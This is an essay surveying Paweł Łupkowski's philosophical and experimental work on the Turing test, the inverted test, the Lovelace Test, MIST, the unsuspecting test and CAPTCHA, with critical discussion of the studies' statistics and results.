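# Paweł Łupkowski on variants of the Turing test, reverse Turing tests and CAPTCHA

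## Łupkowski's reading of the Turing test

In the Turing test, a judge types questions to a hidden respondent and decides whether it is a human or a machine. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the test in "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950) to replace the question of whether machines can think, which he considered too meaningless to deserve discussion. Researchers have since altered almost every part of it. In some versions the judge is a machine, and others restrict the questions. CAPTCHA, the puzzle that many websites use to keep programs out, also derives from the test.

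Paweł Łupkowski is a Polish philosopher and cognitive scientist at Adam Mickiewicz University in Poznań who has written on the Turing test and its variants since the 2000s. He defended his doctorate in 2009 at Maria Curie-Skłodowska University in Lublin and expanded it into a book, *Test Turinga. Perspektywa sędziego* ("The Turing Test: The Judge's Perspective"). The book focuses mainly on the judge, the person asking the questions, whom Łupkowski (2010) thinks earlier writers had neglected.

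### The game and its rules

Turing started from a party game. A man and a woman sit in separate rooms, and an interrogator sends them questions and tries to work out which is which. The man may lie, but the woman answers truthfully. Turing then asked what would happen if a machine took the man's part. On the usual reading, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* also follows, the interrogator now has to tell a machine from a person, and the person tries to help. Turing expected that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questions.

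A few commentators take Turing's wording literally and hold that the machine has to pass as a member of one sex. Łupkowski thinks Turing's other texts show that this reading is wrong. He complains that critics rarely consult those texts and rely instead on the 1950 paper alone or on the popular idea of the test. He reads the paper together with a 1948 report, two 1951 talks, a 1952 BBC discussion and a 1953 chapter on computers and games, and derives from them a simpler game than the familiar one.

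In the two-player version of the Turing test, a judge questions a single respondent, who may be a person or a machine, and gives a verdict. Turing mentions this version in 1950 as *viva voce*, the term for an oral examination, and Łupkowski observes that Turing discusses no other version afterwards. Łupkowski therefore drops the third player and believes that this loses nothing essential. Others disagree, including the philosopher Susan Sterrett, who defends the three-player original. RWTH Aachen's *What Role Does the Hidden Human Play in the Turing Test?* announced a meeting on such questions for July 2026.

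Without the third player, the judge can no longer compare a person's answers with a machine's, and no longer knows that one of the respondents is a machine. A suspicious judge can simply say "machine" every time. To prevent this, Turing asked in the BBC discussion that each member of a jury judge "quite a number of times", and that the respondent sometimes really be a man, so that nobody would say "machine" without thinking. Repetition and real human respondents thus partly make up for the missing player, which makes them more important in Łupkowski's version than they look in a list of rules.

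Repetition also makes the result statistical, but Turing did not specify how many runs a machine needs, how long each should last, or what share of judges it must fool. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the 70 percent and the five minutes as adjustable settings that belong to Turing's prediction, not to the test. It also gives an example of people taking the figures for a pass mark. In 2014 the chatbot Eugene Goostman fooled 33 percent of the judges at a competition, and there were claims that it had passed. But the trial was very small, and a program called PC Therapist had already fooled half of its judges in 1991. Łupkowski does not count a missed date against the test. Turing offered several guesses, and in 1952 he predicted that machines would need at least a hundred years to succeed if no question were off limits.

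The judge should be an ordinary person. Turing wrote of an "average interrogator" in 1950 and said in 1952 that the jury "should not be expert about machines". The judge may ask about anything, including what the respondent had for breakfast, set up a problem, or comment on the answers. The respondent should answer as a human would, and a machine may use tricks to do this, such as waiting before it replies or making spelling mistakes.

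Łupkowski's last rule, that yes/no questions come first, has the weakest support, a single remark in the 1950 paper where Turing supposes "for the present" that the questions are yes/no. Łupkowski infers that Turing had a sequence in mind, with yes/no questions for the weak machines of the time and freer ones later. He may be right, but the sample dialogues in the same paper include a request for a sonnet and a chess problem, which can't be answered yes or no. The rule matters more as a justification for later tests built entirely from yes/no questions than as an account of what Turing intended.

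The two-player reading has better evidence, some of which predates the 1950 paper. Łupkowski (2019), in *Turing's 1948 'Paper Chess Machine' Test*, discusses the experiment that closes the 1948 report. A "paper machine" is a person who carries out a written set of rules with pencil and paper, as a computer would. In the experiment, a rather poor chess player, C, plays against either another poor player or an operator working a paper machine. The two sides sit in different rooms and pass moves between them, and C has to tell which opponent it is. C therefore faces one opponent at a time, sometimes a human one, and has no expertise to rely on. Turing adds that he had done a version of this. Łupkowski calls the experiment a prototype of the Turing test, though he admits that its influence on the 1950 paper is speculation, since Turing never mentions it.

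### What a pass shows

Philosophers have often taken the Turing test to define intelligence as the ability to pass it. John Searle and Ned Block read it roughly this way and attacked it for relying only on behaviour. Łupkowski answers that Turing offered no definition. On the BBC, Turing said that his question was "not the same as 'Do machines think'" but near enough for the purpose, and he suggested calling the machines that pass "Grade A" machines to avoid the argument.

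Łupkowski explains what the test does measure using a scheme from psychology that he credits to Donald Hebb. Intelligence A is the inborn capacity to learn and adapt. Intelligence B is the ability a person has actually developed and shows in behaviour. Intelligence C is what intelligence tests measure, in effect the score. The three overlap only partly, and some of the variation in scores comes from factors other than A and B, such as nerves or poor test-taking skills. Łupkowski places the Turing test under C. He does not intend this as a criticism of the test, since psychologists routinely use such scores to study human intelligence.

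The comparison is good, but psychologists trust a score because they have long experience of how it correlates with other abilities in people. That correlation would have to be shown separately for machines, and a program could get its score from something as shallow as a knack for the test.

Łupkowski treats passing the test as modest evidence of intelligence. The philosopher James Moor had argued that we come to believe in other people's minds by induction from their behaviour, and that we could do the same for computers. Douglas Stalker replied that we believe in other minds because that is our best explanation of what people do. Łupkowski sides with Stalker. On his reading, an intelligent machine will pass the test, so a pass gives some ground to suspect that the machine is intelligent. This is abduction, reasoning from a fact to what would explain it, and its strength depends on how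 weak the competing explanations are.

His view has changed somewhat since then. In the 2019 paper, a pass gives "good reasons to believe that the agent 'thinks'". By 2024 he was warning readers not to interpret success as intelligence at all until there is an agreed definition of thinking that suits machines. The later view fits better with intelligence C, but it also makes a pass much less informative about the old question of whether machines can think.

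### What the judge has to believe

Łupkowski takes Block's second objection, that Turing does not tell us how to choose the judge, more seriously than the one about definitions. An expert might know which problems current machines solve and people get wrong, while someone who had never seen any technology might think a radio was intelligent.

Łupkowski (2011), in *A Formal Approach to Exploring the Interrogator's Perspective in the Turing Test*, turns this worry into a question about strategy. He treats the test as a game in which the respondent begins by claiming to be human, and the judge checks the claim over a number of rounds before accepting or rejecting it. A strategy specifies the judge's next question after each possible answer. It starts from the judge's beliefs about what humans are like, and it separates what the judge wants to know from what the judge asks. For example, a judge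 who wants to know whether the respondent can play chess learns more by posing a chess problem than by asking "Can you play chess?", because the reply to that question is only a declaration.

With a well-built plan, every question bears on the main one and the game ends in a verdict after finitely many steps. The verdict is guaranteed to be correct only if the beliefs the plan started from are true, which Łupkowski calls "a very strong assumption".

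One of his sample questions, whether the invented name "Flugly" would suit a Hollywood star, shows how this can go wrong. The cognitive scientist Robert French calls such questions subcognitive because answering them draws on associations built up by living as a human. A judge might be certain that any human would say no, because the name sounds like "ugly". If a person who learned English late hears nothing wrong with the name and says yes, the judge will follow the plan correctly and still conclude that the person is a machine.

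The verdict also depends a lot on the form of the judge's belief. Some judges may think that one sufficiently human answer is enough to identify a human, so a machine has to be lucky only once. If a judge instead thinks that a human must meet every condition on a list, a person can fail by giving a single odd reply. Łupkowski expects that a real test would mix the two approaches and add statistical rules, such as how many unsatisfactory answers to tolerate, but he does not work those rules out.

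Two judges can therefore question the same respondent and reach opposite verdicts. Łupkowski concedes that this looks like a weakness of the test, but he attributes it to our unclear criteria for being human, which the test did not create. That seems right, but it also means that choosing an ordinary judge, as Turing's rule about experts requires, determines whose beliefs will count without making those beliefs true.

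People who run such tests have tried to avoid the problem. Hugh Loebner, who founded a yearly contest for conversational programs, recommended journalists as judges because they are intelligent and inquisitive, but some of the competing programmers objected. The programmer Robby Garner preferred a representative sample of society. Stuart Watt drafted a standard protocol with fourteen guiding questions, including whether the respondent shows common sense and whether it attributes mental states to others. Łupkowski likes Watt's protocol best, and says it would move the difficulty from choosing judges to choosing questions. The protocol could still contain a false belief about humans, but other people could at least inspect it there.

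### Machines with every answer ready

Łupkowski's latest statement of the rules is *Straw Man Fallacy of the Complete Conversation System Claim* (Łupkowski 2024), a paper in the journal *Diametros* that has been online since August 2024 and is part of the 2025 volume. He again stresses that judges must judge repeatedly and sometimes meet a real human, but he mainly defends the test against thought experiments about machines that have every answer ready.

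Block's thought experiment is the most detailed. The test is limited to one hour. Programmers write down every string of characters that a judge could type in that time, and one sensible reply to each. They then list everything the judge could type next, with one reply to each, and continue until they have covered every possible hour of conversation. The machine only looks up its replies. It would pass the test, but nobody would want to say that it thinks. Stanisław Lem had imagined a planet-sized gramophone with recorded answers, and Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had imagined a machine with a dictionary of responses. Łupkowski groups Searle's "Chinese Room" with these examples. In it, a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following a rulebook.

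Łupkowski replies that these arguments attack a straw man. They show that a pass does not establish intelligence A or B, but on his reading Turing was concerned only with C. This defends Turing fairly well, since the remark about "Grade A" machines supports it. It works less well for Łupkowski's own earlier position. If a pass is evidence of thinking because thinking would explain it, then a giant table of replies is a rival explanation that one has to rule out. Łupkowski allows that the arguments may still be useful against the broader idea that the mind is a kind of computation.

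His other reply is that no such complete system could exist. It relies on a result that Łupkowski and Wiśniewski proved in *Turing Interrogative Games* (2011). In their game, the interrogator sets a condition and asks a question, and the machine must give an answer that is correct under that condition. The machine loses if it fails once, and the interrogator decides when to stop. If the language contains a certain kind of question, with infinitely many possible answers that no program could list, the interrogator can extend any game the machine is winning into one that it loses. This result is a problem for the test because it holds for every machine, "even a thinking one".

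The result doesn't seem to work against Block. The interrogator needs a game with no fixed limit, but Block allows an hour, in which a judge can type only finitely many things. Łupkowski grants that an unlimited game is itself largely a thought experiment. The 2010 book draws a more practical lesson from an earlier version of the argument: a judge who is talking to a person can never safely conclude "human", because the question that would expose a machine may be one nobody has asked yet.

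The *Diametros* paper discusses current chatbots only in a single footnote. Łupkowski writes there that ChatGPT's command of everyday language is just what the Turing test is about, and that he expects people to run the test on it. He calls what the results would mean psychologically "an open question".

Łupkowski and Jurowska, in *The Minimum Intelligent Signal Test (MIST)*, call the judge's perspective one of the central issues of the test. The variants differ in who judges, what is asked and what the participants know. The judge is the machine under test in Watt's inverted test and a program in CAPTCHA. MIST allows only yes/no questions, while in the Lovelace Test the machine's designers are asked to explain its output. In the unsuspecting Turing test, nobody tells the participants that one of the others may be a program.

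## The inverted test, the Lovelace Test and CAPTCHA compared

Łupkowski's 2010 book then describes three tests that other researchers proposed in place of Turing's: the inverted test, the Lovelace Test and MIST. It next covers CAPTCHA, which Łupkowski treats as a practical use of Turing's idea. The judge is a machine in both the inverted test and CAPTCHA, and people often call them by the same name.

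### Watt's inverted test

Stuart Watt, whose draft protocol Łupkowski recommends to human judges, proposed the inverted test in 1996. It grew out of a worry about those judges. People attribute minds very readily, sometimes almost regardless of how the thing in front of them behaves. Watt's paper, *Naive psychology and the inverted Turing test*, puts this down to "naive psychology", an evolved faculty for predicting and understanding what others do. Łupkowski credits the idea to the philosopher Andy Clark, who argued in 1987 that people do not understand one another by applying a rough theory. Clark thought they rely on a set of skills that developed along with human social life and make quick cooperation possible. (The term itself is older. Watt (1998), in *Seeing things as people*, his doctoral thesis, traces it to Heider in 1958.)

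If this faculty affects every verdict, a machine without it should judge differently from a person. Watt therefore makes the machine under test the judge. It passes if it cannot tell two humans apart, or a human from a machine that passes the ordinary Turing test, but can tell a human from any machine that human judges would catch. Its verdicts should show "the same regularities and anomalies" as a person's, so it has to make the mistakes people make, and it would fail if it caught programs that fool human judges. Watt meant the test to be run many times and the machine's results compared statistically with those of human judges.

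The thesis words the condition slightly differently, requiring that the machine be unable to tell a human from a machine "of the same class as itself". This makes the test much harder. If human judges can easily spot machines of that class, the machine has to spot them too, because people can, but also has to miss them, because they are its own kind. Only a machine whose kind already passes the ordinary test can meet both demands. The 1996 wording allows a machine to judge people well without being able to pose as a person, which seems closer to what Watt intended.

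He also thought the inverted test would correct an imbalance. People charitably repair what a machine says, filling gaps and overlooking oddities, but machines could not do the same for people. The ordinary test lets the machine benefit from this help without measuring whether the machine can help people in the same way.

### French's mindless judge

Robert French replied in the same year that a program with no mind could pass. Łupkowski sets out the argument in two steps.

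The first step adds a meta-judge. A human judge in room 1 and a machine judge in room 2 both question the players in rooms 3 and 4. The meta-judge knows who the players are but not which judge is the machine. The meta-judge tells both judges to imagine they are judging a Turing test and to report whether the players are a human and a machine or two humans. If the meta-judge cannot tell the judges apart by their reports, the machine judge has passed the inverted test. But this is just an ordinary Turing test in which the interrogator asks about other people. *Self-recognition in conversational agents* (2020) records the same objection and compares it to the way a universal Turing machine can simulate other machines.

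In the second step, French describes the machine judge's program. He supposes that both judges ask only subcognitive questions, like the one about the name "Flugly". Researchers put a long list of these questions to a large sample of people and store the answers as a "human subcognitive profile". The machine judge reads questions from the list, compares each reply with the profile, and says "human" if the match is good. French concludes that the machine will do as well as a human judge who asks similar questions, although it understands nothing. *The Turing Test: the first 50 years* (French, 2000) describes an interrogator using the same list and profile in the ordinary test, whereas here the program uses them without an interrogator.

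In his thesis, Watt answers general versions of both objections. He mostly concedes the first, accepting that a careful ordinary test with no time limit should normally detect naive psychology. But he doubts that people could conduct the test that carefully, because they see minds so readily. The inverted test therefore has an advantage "in practice if not in principle". On the second, he says that faking an inability to tell humans from machines is trivial, but faking a human level of skill at this seems to take all the knowledge needed to pass the ordinary test.

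French's program directly challenges that last claim, though it challenges the skill better than the errors. Its profile records how people answer questions, not how they judge answers, which is what Watt's criterion concerns. The program would mark down a late learner of English for every unusual reply, whereas a human judge might notice the foreign phrasing and make allowances. A human judge might also be fooled by a joke that the program would ignore. To reproduce such verdicts, the program would need a second profile, of human judgements. Researchers could collect one, so French's point still holds in principle. But his example relies heavily on the assumption that the human judge also asks only subcognitive questions.

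Another weakness of the profile is that a program can match it. Turney's program had no body or human upbringing, but it gave suitable answers to a sample of French's own questions by using statistics from a search engine that indexed about 350 million web pages. A judge without a mind might therefore pass a program that also lacks one. *The Meta-Turing Test* (2022) gives a simpler example of a mechanical judge, a program that only administers Winograd schemas, which are sentences whose pronouns a reader needs common sense to interpret. The paper proposes requiring the machine both to ask and to answer questions, in the hope that a human partner would notice the trick.

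### Language models as judges

Nobody had a machine worth testing in this way in 1996. Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans in displaced and inverted Turing tests*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 500 transcripts of earlier Turing tests and asked them to judge whether each respondent was a person or a machine. Half of the respondents were people. The original human interrogators were right 64.8 percent of the time, compared with 31.4 percent for GPT-3.5 and 36.4 percent for GPT-4, both well below chance. However, both models identified ELIZA, a simple chatbot from 1966, as a machine every time.

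The comparison was not quite fair, because the models could only read transcripts, while the original judges had chosen their own questions. Rathi and colleagues therefore also gave the transcripts to 109 students. In *Judging the Judges*, Rathi, Bergen and Jones (2025) repeated the experiment with new conversations and a newer model, GPT-4o, this time drawing the questioners and the readers from the same group of students.

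| Judge, reading transcripts | Verdicts correct | Real people judged human | Best program judged human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, 2024 | 48.6% | 58.2% | 78% |
| GPT-4, 2024 | 36.4% | 34.8% | 70.9% |
| Students, 2025 | 60% | 73% | 84% |
| GPT-4o, 2025 | 49% | 92% | 95% |

Under Watt's criterion, an error that people also make counts in the machine's favour. Like the students, the models made a large error of this kind when they judged the best program to be human more often than they judged real people to be. In 2025 this program was GPT-4o itself, instructed to write informally and make spelling mistakes.

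The rest of the pattern does not match. GPT-4 classified most real people as machines, while GPT-4o labelled 81 percent of all transcripts "human". Rathi and colleagues measured agreement between judges on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The students who read the transcripts scored 0.54 with one another and 0.43 with the original questioners. GPT-4o scored 0.27 with the students and 0.20 with the questioners. Its judgements differed from people's even where its overall accuracy was not far from theirs.

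Accuracy is a poor guide here anyway. In the 2025 experiment, 395 of the 616 conversations were with programs, so a judge who said "machine" every time would have been right 64 percent of the time, the same as the human questioners. In the 2024 paper, GPT-4's accuracy rose to 58 percent when it read 50 transcripts in a row and could look back at its earlier verdicts. Rathi and colleagues say that this matches the students' 58.2 percent, but elsewhere the paper gives that figure as the share of real people whom the students judged human. The students' accuracy was 48.6 percent, so GPT-4 was more accurate than they were, which is also a mismatch on Watt's terms.

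The 2025 paper questions whether agreement with human verdicts is a meaningful standard, since people agree only moderately among themselves. This seems too pessimistic, because Watt's comparison is statistical and can test whether a machine differs from the human judges more than they differ from each other. GPT-4o did differ more, but much newer models might not, and a proper inverted test would also let the models ask the questions.

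### The Lovelace Test

The Lovelace Test does not require a judge to guess who is human. Its name comes from Ada Lovelace's remark that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's nineteenth-century design for a mechanical computer, could not originate anything and could do only what we know how to order it to do. In French's summary, Turing answered that a machine capable of learning might well do things its programmer could not have anticipated.

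Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci (2001), in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*, thought that Turing's test had encouraged trickery. Programmers who wanted to pass it wrote programs to fool people, and knew perfectly well that they were doing so. Their alternative makes the programmer's knowledge part of the test. A system passes if it meets two conditions:

- It produces at least one output that its designer, or someone with the designer's knowledge and resources, cannot explain by appeal to the system's architecture, stored knowledge and basic functions.
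- The output comes from a process that the system can repeat, and not from an error.

The designer may take as long as seems right to find an explanation, though Bringsjord and colleagues set a common-sense limit of a few years.

Their example is a story-writing game. A person and a machine receive the same sentence, such as the one in which Kafka's Gregor Samsa wakes up as an insect, and each writes a story of about 500 words. Readers assess the stories for literary value, coherence and originality. Bringsjord and Ferrucci had built a program, BRUTUS, that did very well at this sort of game. It still fails the Lovelace Test, because they wrote its algorithms and can explain exactly how it produces a story.

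According to Łupkowski, Bringsjord believes that no artificial system can pass the Lovelace Test. The passage he quotes contains a more cautious claim, that something which only processes information probably cannot pass, because what Lovelace wanted may require a kind of autonomy that goes beyond ordinary causation and mathematics. This reason doesn't fit the test very well, because the two conditions concern what the designer can explain, and a designer may fail to explain a process that is entirely causal and mathematical.

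Neural networks have made this gap hard to ignore. Their designers choose an architecture and a training procedure, but training sets a very large number of internal values. If such a network produces a story, its designers often cannot explain why the story ends as it does. They can usually reproduce the story by running the network again with the same input and random choices. The network therefore passes the Lovelace Test on a natural reading of its two conditions.

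The Lovelace Test requires an explanation of the program's behaviour at a higher level than its individual calculations, and for neural networks such an explanation is often missing. The designers can trace every multiplication that led to the story, but if that counted as an explanation, no program could ever pass. Philosophers had a similar argument in the 1970s, when Richard Purtill objected to the Turing test that a machine's output depends on what the programmer put in and can be explained that way. Geoffrey Sampson answered that fixing the program and its inputs does not make its behaviour predictable at a higher level.

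Designers may be unable to explain dull outputs too. A network that sorts photographs may label one of them "teapot" every time for reasons its designers cannot find, but nobody would call the label creative. Literary quality and originality matter in the story game, yet neither appears in the two conditions. Mind Matters' *Thinking Machines?* (2020), an article on the test, insists that surprising results are not the same as creativity. Unexplained results are not the same as creativity either. A system could also pass today and fail in five years because researchers had learned to read its internal workings, even though the system and its story had not changed. Designers' inability to explain an output was a reasonable sign of something unusual when people wrote programs line by line, but it is now normal for a large class of machines and therefore a poor sign of creativity.

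### Why CAPTCHA is not an inverted test

CAPTCHA stands for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". A program generates a task that most people find easy and other programs find hard, such as reading a distorted word, and checks the reply. Moni Naor, whom Łupkowski credits with the idea, called it an automated Turing test. Others prefer "reverse Turing test", which is easy to confuse with Watt's inverted test. Rathi and colleagues use "inverted" and "reverse" as synonyms and mention CAPTCHA under that heading. The confusion is worse in Polish, because Łupkowski's book uses the same phrase, *odwrócony test Turinga*, for both.

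Łupkowski nevertheless distinguishes Watt's inverted test from CAPTCHA and calls their likeness superficial. Watt's test assesses the abilities of the machine acting as judge, while a CAPTCHA assesses the respondent. The judge in a CAPTCHA uses human knowledge or skill that the designers have built in so that the test can run automatically.

Łupkowski is right about who is being tested, but "skill" overstates what the program does. A program that distorts a word does not have to be able to read the result, because it already has the original word. Where the task is to say what a picture shows, the program usually relies on labels that people supplied. Here a CAPTCHA closely resembles French's mindless judge, since both compare a reply with stored human answers and understand neither. French offered his program as an objection to the inverted test, but for a website that wants to keep out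 spam, a judge that needs no understanding is useful because it costs less to run.

The two judges also have different standards of success. A CAPTCHA that could detect programs which fool every human judge would be excellent, but it would fail Watt's test because it would be more accurate than human judges. A CAPTCHA that rejects a real person has made a mistake, even if a human judge would have made the same one.

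Łupkowski adds that Turing's judge can ask a series of questions, while a CAPTCHA normally judges users on one task, because they have other things to do. The judging program cannot follow up a strange answer or give a nervous respondent a second topic. In principle, a CAPTCHA's code and data should also be public, and its security should depend only on the difficulty of the task. French's judge would not work under this requirement, because any program with a copy of the profile could look up the right replies.

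Openness also separates CAPTCHA from the Lovelace Test. A program can pass a CAPTCHA even if its author can explain every step, and nobody takes its success as a sign of creativity.

### Are they all tests of input and output?

Łupkowski concludes that the inverted test, the Lovelace Test and MIST (which scores yes/no answers against answers collected from people) all remain tests of input and output. Each uses a narrower criterion of intelligence than Turing's and compares what a system does with what people do. He thinks this makes them more practical than proposals that add demands to the Turing test.

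This is clearly correct for MIST and the inverted test. MIST depends only on the answers and the inverted test only on the verdicts, which is why French's program is a threat.

The Lovelace Test doesn't belong in the same group as the inverted test and CAPTCHA. Suppose that BRUTUS and a neural network produce the same story from the same opening sentence. BRUTUS fails because its designers can explain how it produced the story, while the network may pass because its designers cannot. Any difference in their results therefore depends on what the designers know about the mechanism, not on the input or output. Neither of the test's conditions refers to how a person would write. Łupkowski himself says the test is attractive because imitating behaviour is not enough to pass it, which is hard to reconcile with grouping it with the others. The test is also not especially practical, since a verdict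 may have to wait several years for the designers to give up.

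## Experiments in which people are the judges

Łupkowski has also run experiments on two of the variants, MIST and the unsuspecting Turing test. Łupkowski and Jurowska present both as ways to reduce the judge's influence on the result, and like them partly because researchers can check their assumptions. This influence is easiest to see in the Loebner contest.

### What Loebner's judges knew

A judge in the Loebner contest talked to a person and a program and had to say which was which. Łupkowski and Rybacka (2016) write in *Non-cooperative Strategies of Players in the Loebner Contest* that the contest's biggest drawback is that the judge knows one of them is a program. A program therefore couldn't succeed just by holding a decent conversation, because it had to seem at least as human as the person. The judges also never had a normal conversation, since their whole purpose was to identify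 the contestants. The organisers never awarded the grand prize, reserved for a program that passed robustly, and according to *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) the contest ended in 2020.

Turing's three-player game, where the judge knows just as much, has the same drawback. The complaint therefore carries more weight for someone who prefers the two-player version, as Łupkowski does.

To see how odd these conversations were, Łupkowski and Rybacka applied Brian Plüss's measure of non-cooperation to transcripts from 2009 to 2012. As Plüss and Piwek (2016) explain in *Measuring Non-cooperation in Dialogue*, speakers create obligations for each other, for example by asking a question that the other person should answer, and the measure shows how far they depart from the conventions for doing this. Łupkowski (2013), in *Measuring the non-cooperation of players*, had already tried it on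 four rounds of the 2010 contest.

Both papers score the judges as well as the programs, which is sensible because a judge who ignores a reply and changes the subject also makes the conversation strange. But a judge and a program can get the same score for very different reasons. The judge may be checking whether the program can follow, while a program that changes the subject has often failed to understand.

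### MIST and its answer key

Chris McKinstry proposed MIST in 1997. He complained that the Turing test is all or nothing, so it can only tell researchers that they have built an intelligent system after they have done it. He wanted a test that could detect small amounts of human-like intelligence and that a computer could run. Allowing only yes/no questions also prevents the evasive replies that are common in the Loebner transcripts. The procedure has four steps:

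1. Researchers collect yes/no questions that people can answer, along with people's answers. About half of the answers should be "yes".
2. The machine answers the questions in random order, with a new order for each trial.
3. A judge marks each answer as consistent or inconsistent with human intelligence. McKinstry thought that a program could easily do this.
4. The score is the percentage of consistent answers, and it should be above 50.

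The questions, such as "Are you a rock?" or "Is Greece a country?", are about common knowledge. McKinstry called a question paired with its answer a "mindpixel" and collected them from untrained internet users from 2000 to 2005.

If a test has 50 questions and people answer "yes" to 25 of them, a machine that guesses will match people on 25 questions on average. A machine that always says "yes" will match them on exactly 25, so the even split keeps it from doing better than chance. The standard deviation for guessing is √(50 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 3.5. A machine with 32 matches is therefore about two standard deviations above chance, and a guessing machine would get 32 or more matches only about 3 percent of the time.

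Such a machine still disagrees with people on 18 questions, some of which may be as easy as the one about Greece. With 5,000 questions, a score of 51.4 percent would be just as unlikely to result from guessing. A score above 50 percent can therefore show that the machine is not merely guessing, but the size of the score is a much better measure of how human-like its answers are.

### Do people agree about the answers?

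Łupkowski and Jurowska (2019) tested whether MIST is as easy for people as McKinstry believed. They took 50 questions from his collection and recruited 263 people through social media and internet forums. Of these, 137 answered the questions. The other 126 acted as judges, who saw each question with an answer and rated the answer from 1 ("I strongly agree") to 5 ("I strongly disagree"). The judges were told that the answers came from a computer program, but they were the stored answers from McKinstry's project.

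The two hypotheses were that the judges would largely agree with one another, and that the people answering the questions would too. Łupkowski and Jurowska measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which compares how often two people choose the same option with how often they would do so by chance:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here P is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected if everyone chose at random, using each option as often as the whole group did. Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance agreement gives 0.

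The people answering the questions reached 0.79, and the judges only 0.05. Łupkowski and Jurowska conclude that MIST questions are easy to answer but the answers are hard to evaluate.

The judges' comments show some of the difficulty. One judge, told that Napoleon is dead, replied that a roommate's cat called Napoleon was perfectly well. Others did not know what SETI was, or considered the claim that war is not better than peace controversial. People who would have answered such questions without hesitation looked for exceptions when they had to judge someone else's answer.

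But the two kappas are not really comparable. Fleiss' kappa treats the options as unrelated categories, so two judges who both accept an answer, one choosing "strongly agree" and the other the next point on the scale, count as disagreeing just as much as judges who choose "strongly agree" and "strongly disagree".

The choice of answers makes this worse. Nearly all of them were obviously right, so most ratings probably fell at one end of the scale, which makes chance agreement high. If every judge accepted all the answers, giving 90 percent of them a 1 and a random 10 percent a 2, any two judges would give the same rating 82 percent of the time. Chance agreement would also be 82 percent, so kappa would be 0.

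The yes/no questionnaire doesn't have this problem. Its stored answers were 25 "yes" and 25 "no", so chance agreement was about 50 percent. At that level, a kappa of 0.79 means that two people gave the same answer about 90 percent of the time. Raw agreement of 82 and 90 percent could therefore produce kappas of 0 and 0.79, respectively.

The groups also differed in gender and age. Women made up 83 percent of the judges and 40 percent of the other group, and the average ages were 38 and 29. A better experiment would assign people to the two tasks at random, give the judges McKinstry's own two options, and mix in answers that people would not normally give. The comments from this experiment are better evidence than its kappa that judging is harder than answering.

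Łupkowski and Jurowska don't regard their results as a conclusive argument against MIST. They still consider it one of the best alternatives to the Turing test, because automatic scoring reduces the judge's influence. The high agreement among the people answering supports this, since an answer key is only useful if people mostly give the same answers. The key still contains somebody's opinions, such as that extraterrestrial life is possible.

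### Questions that no longer expose machines

Łupkowski and Jurowska also argue against McKinstry's assumption that his questions are hard for machines. McKinstry had recommended French's subcognitive questions as a model. Some of these involve rating banana splits as medicine, purses as weapons, or the smell of a wet bath towel.

Turney's program used word statistics to rate "Flugly" as a name on a scale from 1 to 10. It gave a 1 for a glamorous actress, a 2 for an accountant in a W. C. Fields comedy and a 10 for a child's teddy bear. French had predicted the same order, but he thought the name would be good for the comic character, which hardly fits a rating of 2. Turney defended the rating with an informal survey.

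The same method scored about 74 percent on two sets of synonym questions from English tests for foreign learners. Łupkowski and Jurowska also mention IBM's Watson, which beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. They conclude that the kind of common-sense question recommended for MIST is easy for modern computers too.

None of this directly tests MIST, because Turney's program rated associations rather than answering the 50 questions in the study. "Is Idaho in Europe?" requires a fact, while the question about Flugly requires a feel for how a name sounds. But the argument is convincing against French's claim that questions like the one about Flugly would always reveal a computer, since one counterexample refutes it.

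Language models have made the argument stronger. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, found that asking about human experiences was one of the least effective ways to identify a model. They suggest this is because the training text contains so many descriptions of being in love or feeling the wind on one's face. Models may still have gaps in narrower areas. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, cite an earlier test among rock climbers in which a model got the facts and slang right but could not talk convincingly about fear.

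### Players who do not know they are judging

Michael Mauldin described the unsuspecting Turing test in 1994, after he had put a program called ChatterBot into TinyMud, a text-based multiplayer online game. Other players often took it for a human. Mauldin said this was because they assumed everyone in the game was a person and gave the program "the benefit of the doubt until it makes a major gaffe". The unsuspecting test removes the suspicion that distorts the Loebner contest, but it is much easier for the program because nobody is trying to catch it.

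Łupkowski and Krajewska (2018), in *Immersion level and bot player identification in a multiplayer online game*, tried the idea in *World of Warships*, where two teams of ships fight each other. A player's own team always consists of people, but the opposing team can be all people or all bots. The 30 participants were new to the game. Half played other games at least a few times a week, and the other half rarely or never. After a training session, each participant fought one opposing team for about ten minutes and then said whether it was made up of people or bots.

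The players also filled in a questionnaire on immersion, or how absorbed they had been in the game, with a maximum score of 135. Łupkowski and Krajewska expected experienced players to be more immersed, and more immersed players to be worse at identifying their opponents because they would give those opponents more credit.

Neither hypothesis was confirmed. The experienced players scored 95.5 for immersion on average and the casual players 98.2. The experienced players identified their opponents correctly 73 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for the casual players. Neither difference was significant. The test that Łupkowski and Krajewska report for the second hypothesis compares experienced players with casual ones rather than immersion with accuracy, so it leaves the original question open.

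Fifteen people per group are far too few to settle even the simpler comparison. The percentages stand for 11 and 8 correct answers, which are compatible with experienced players being anywhere from 54 percentage points better than casual players to 14 points worse. A study would need about 90 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a real difference of 20 points. The figures themselves are also in some doubt, because the casual players' mistakes described in the paper add up to eight, while the percentage implies seven.

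Experienced players recognised all seven human teams but took four of the eight bot teams for people, which looks like the benefit of the doubt that Mauldin described. Casual players mistook people for bots more often than bots for people. Some participants thought chaotic play was a sign of humans, and others a sign of bots. The experienced players were more confident, and were often surprised to learn that they were wrong.

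The study also may not closely resemble Mauldin's test. His program had to talk, whereas the participants here were mostly busy steering and shooting, and some said that they had not communicated at all. The final question also told them that their opponents might have been bots, so they were no longer unsuspecting when they judged them from memory. Mauldin could observe how players treated ChatterBot, and a future study could similarly compare how people behave towards bots and towards other people.

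### Language models face suspicious judges

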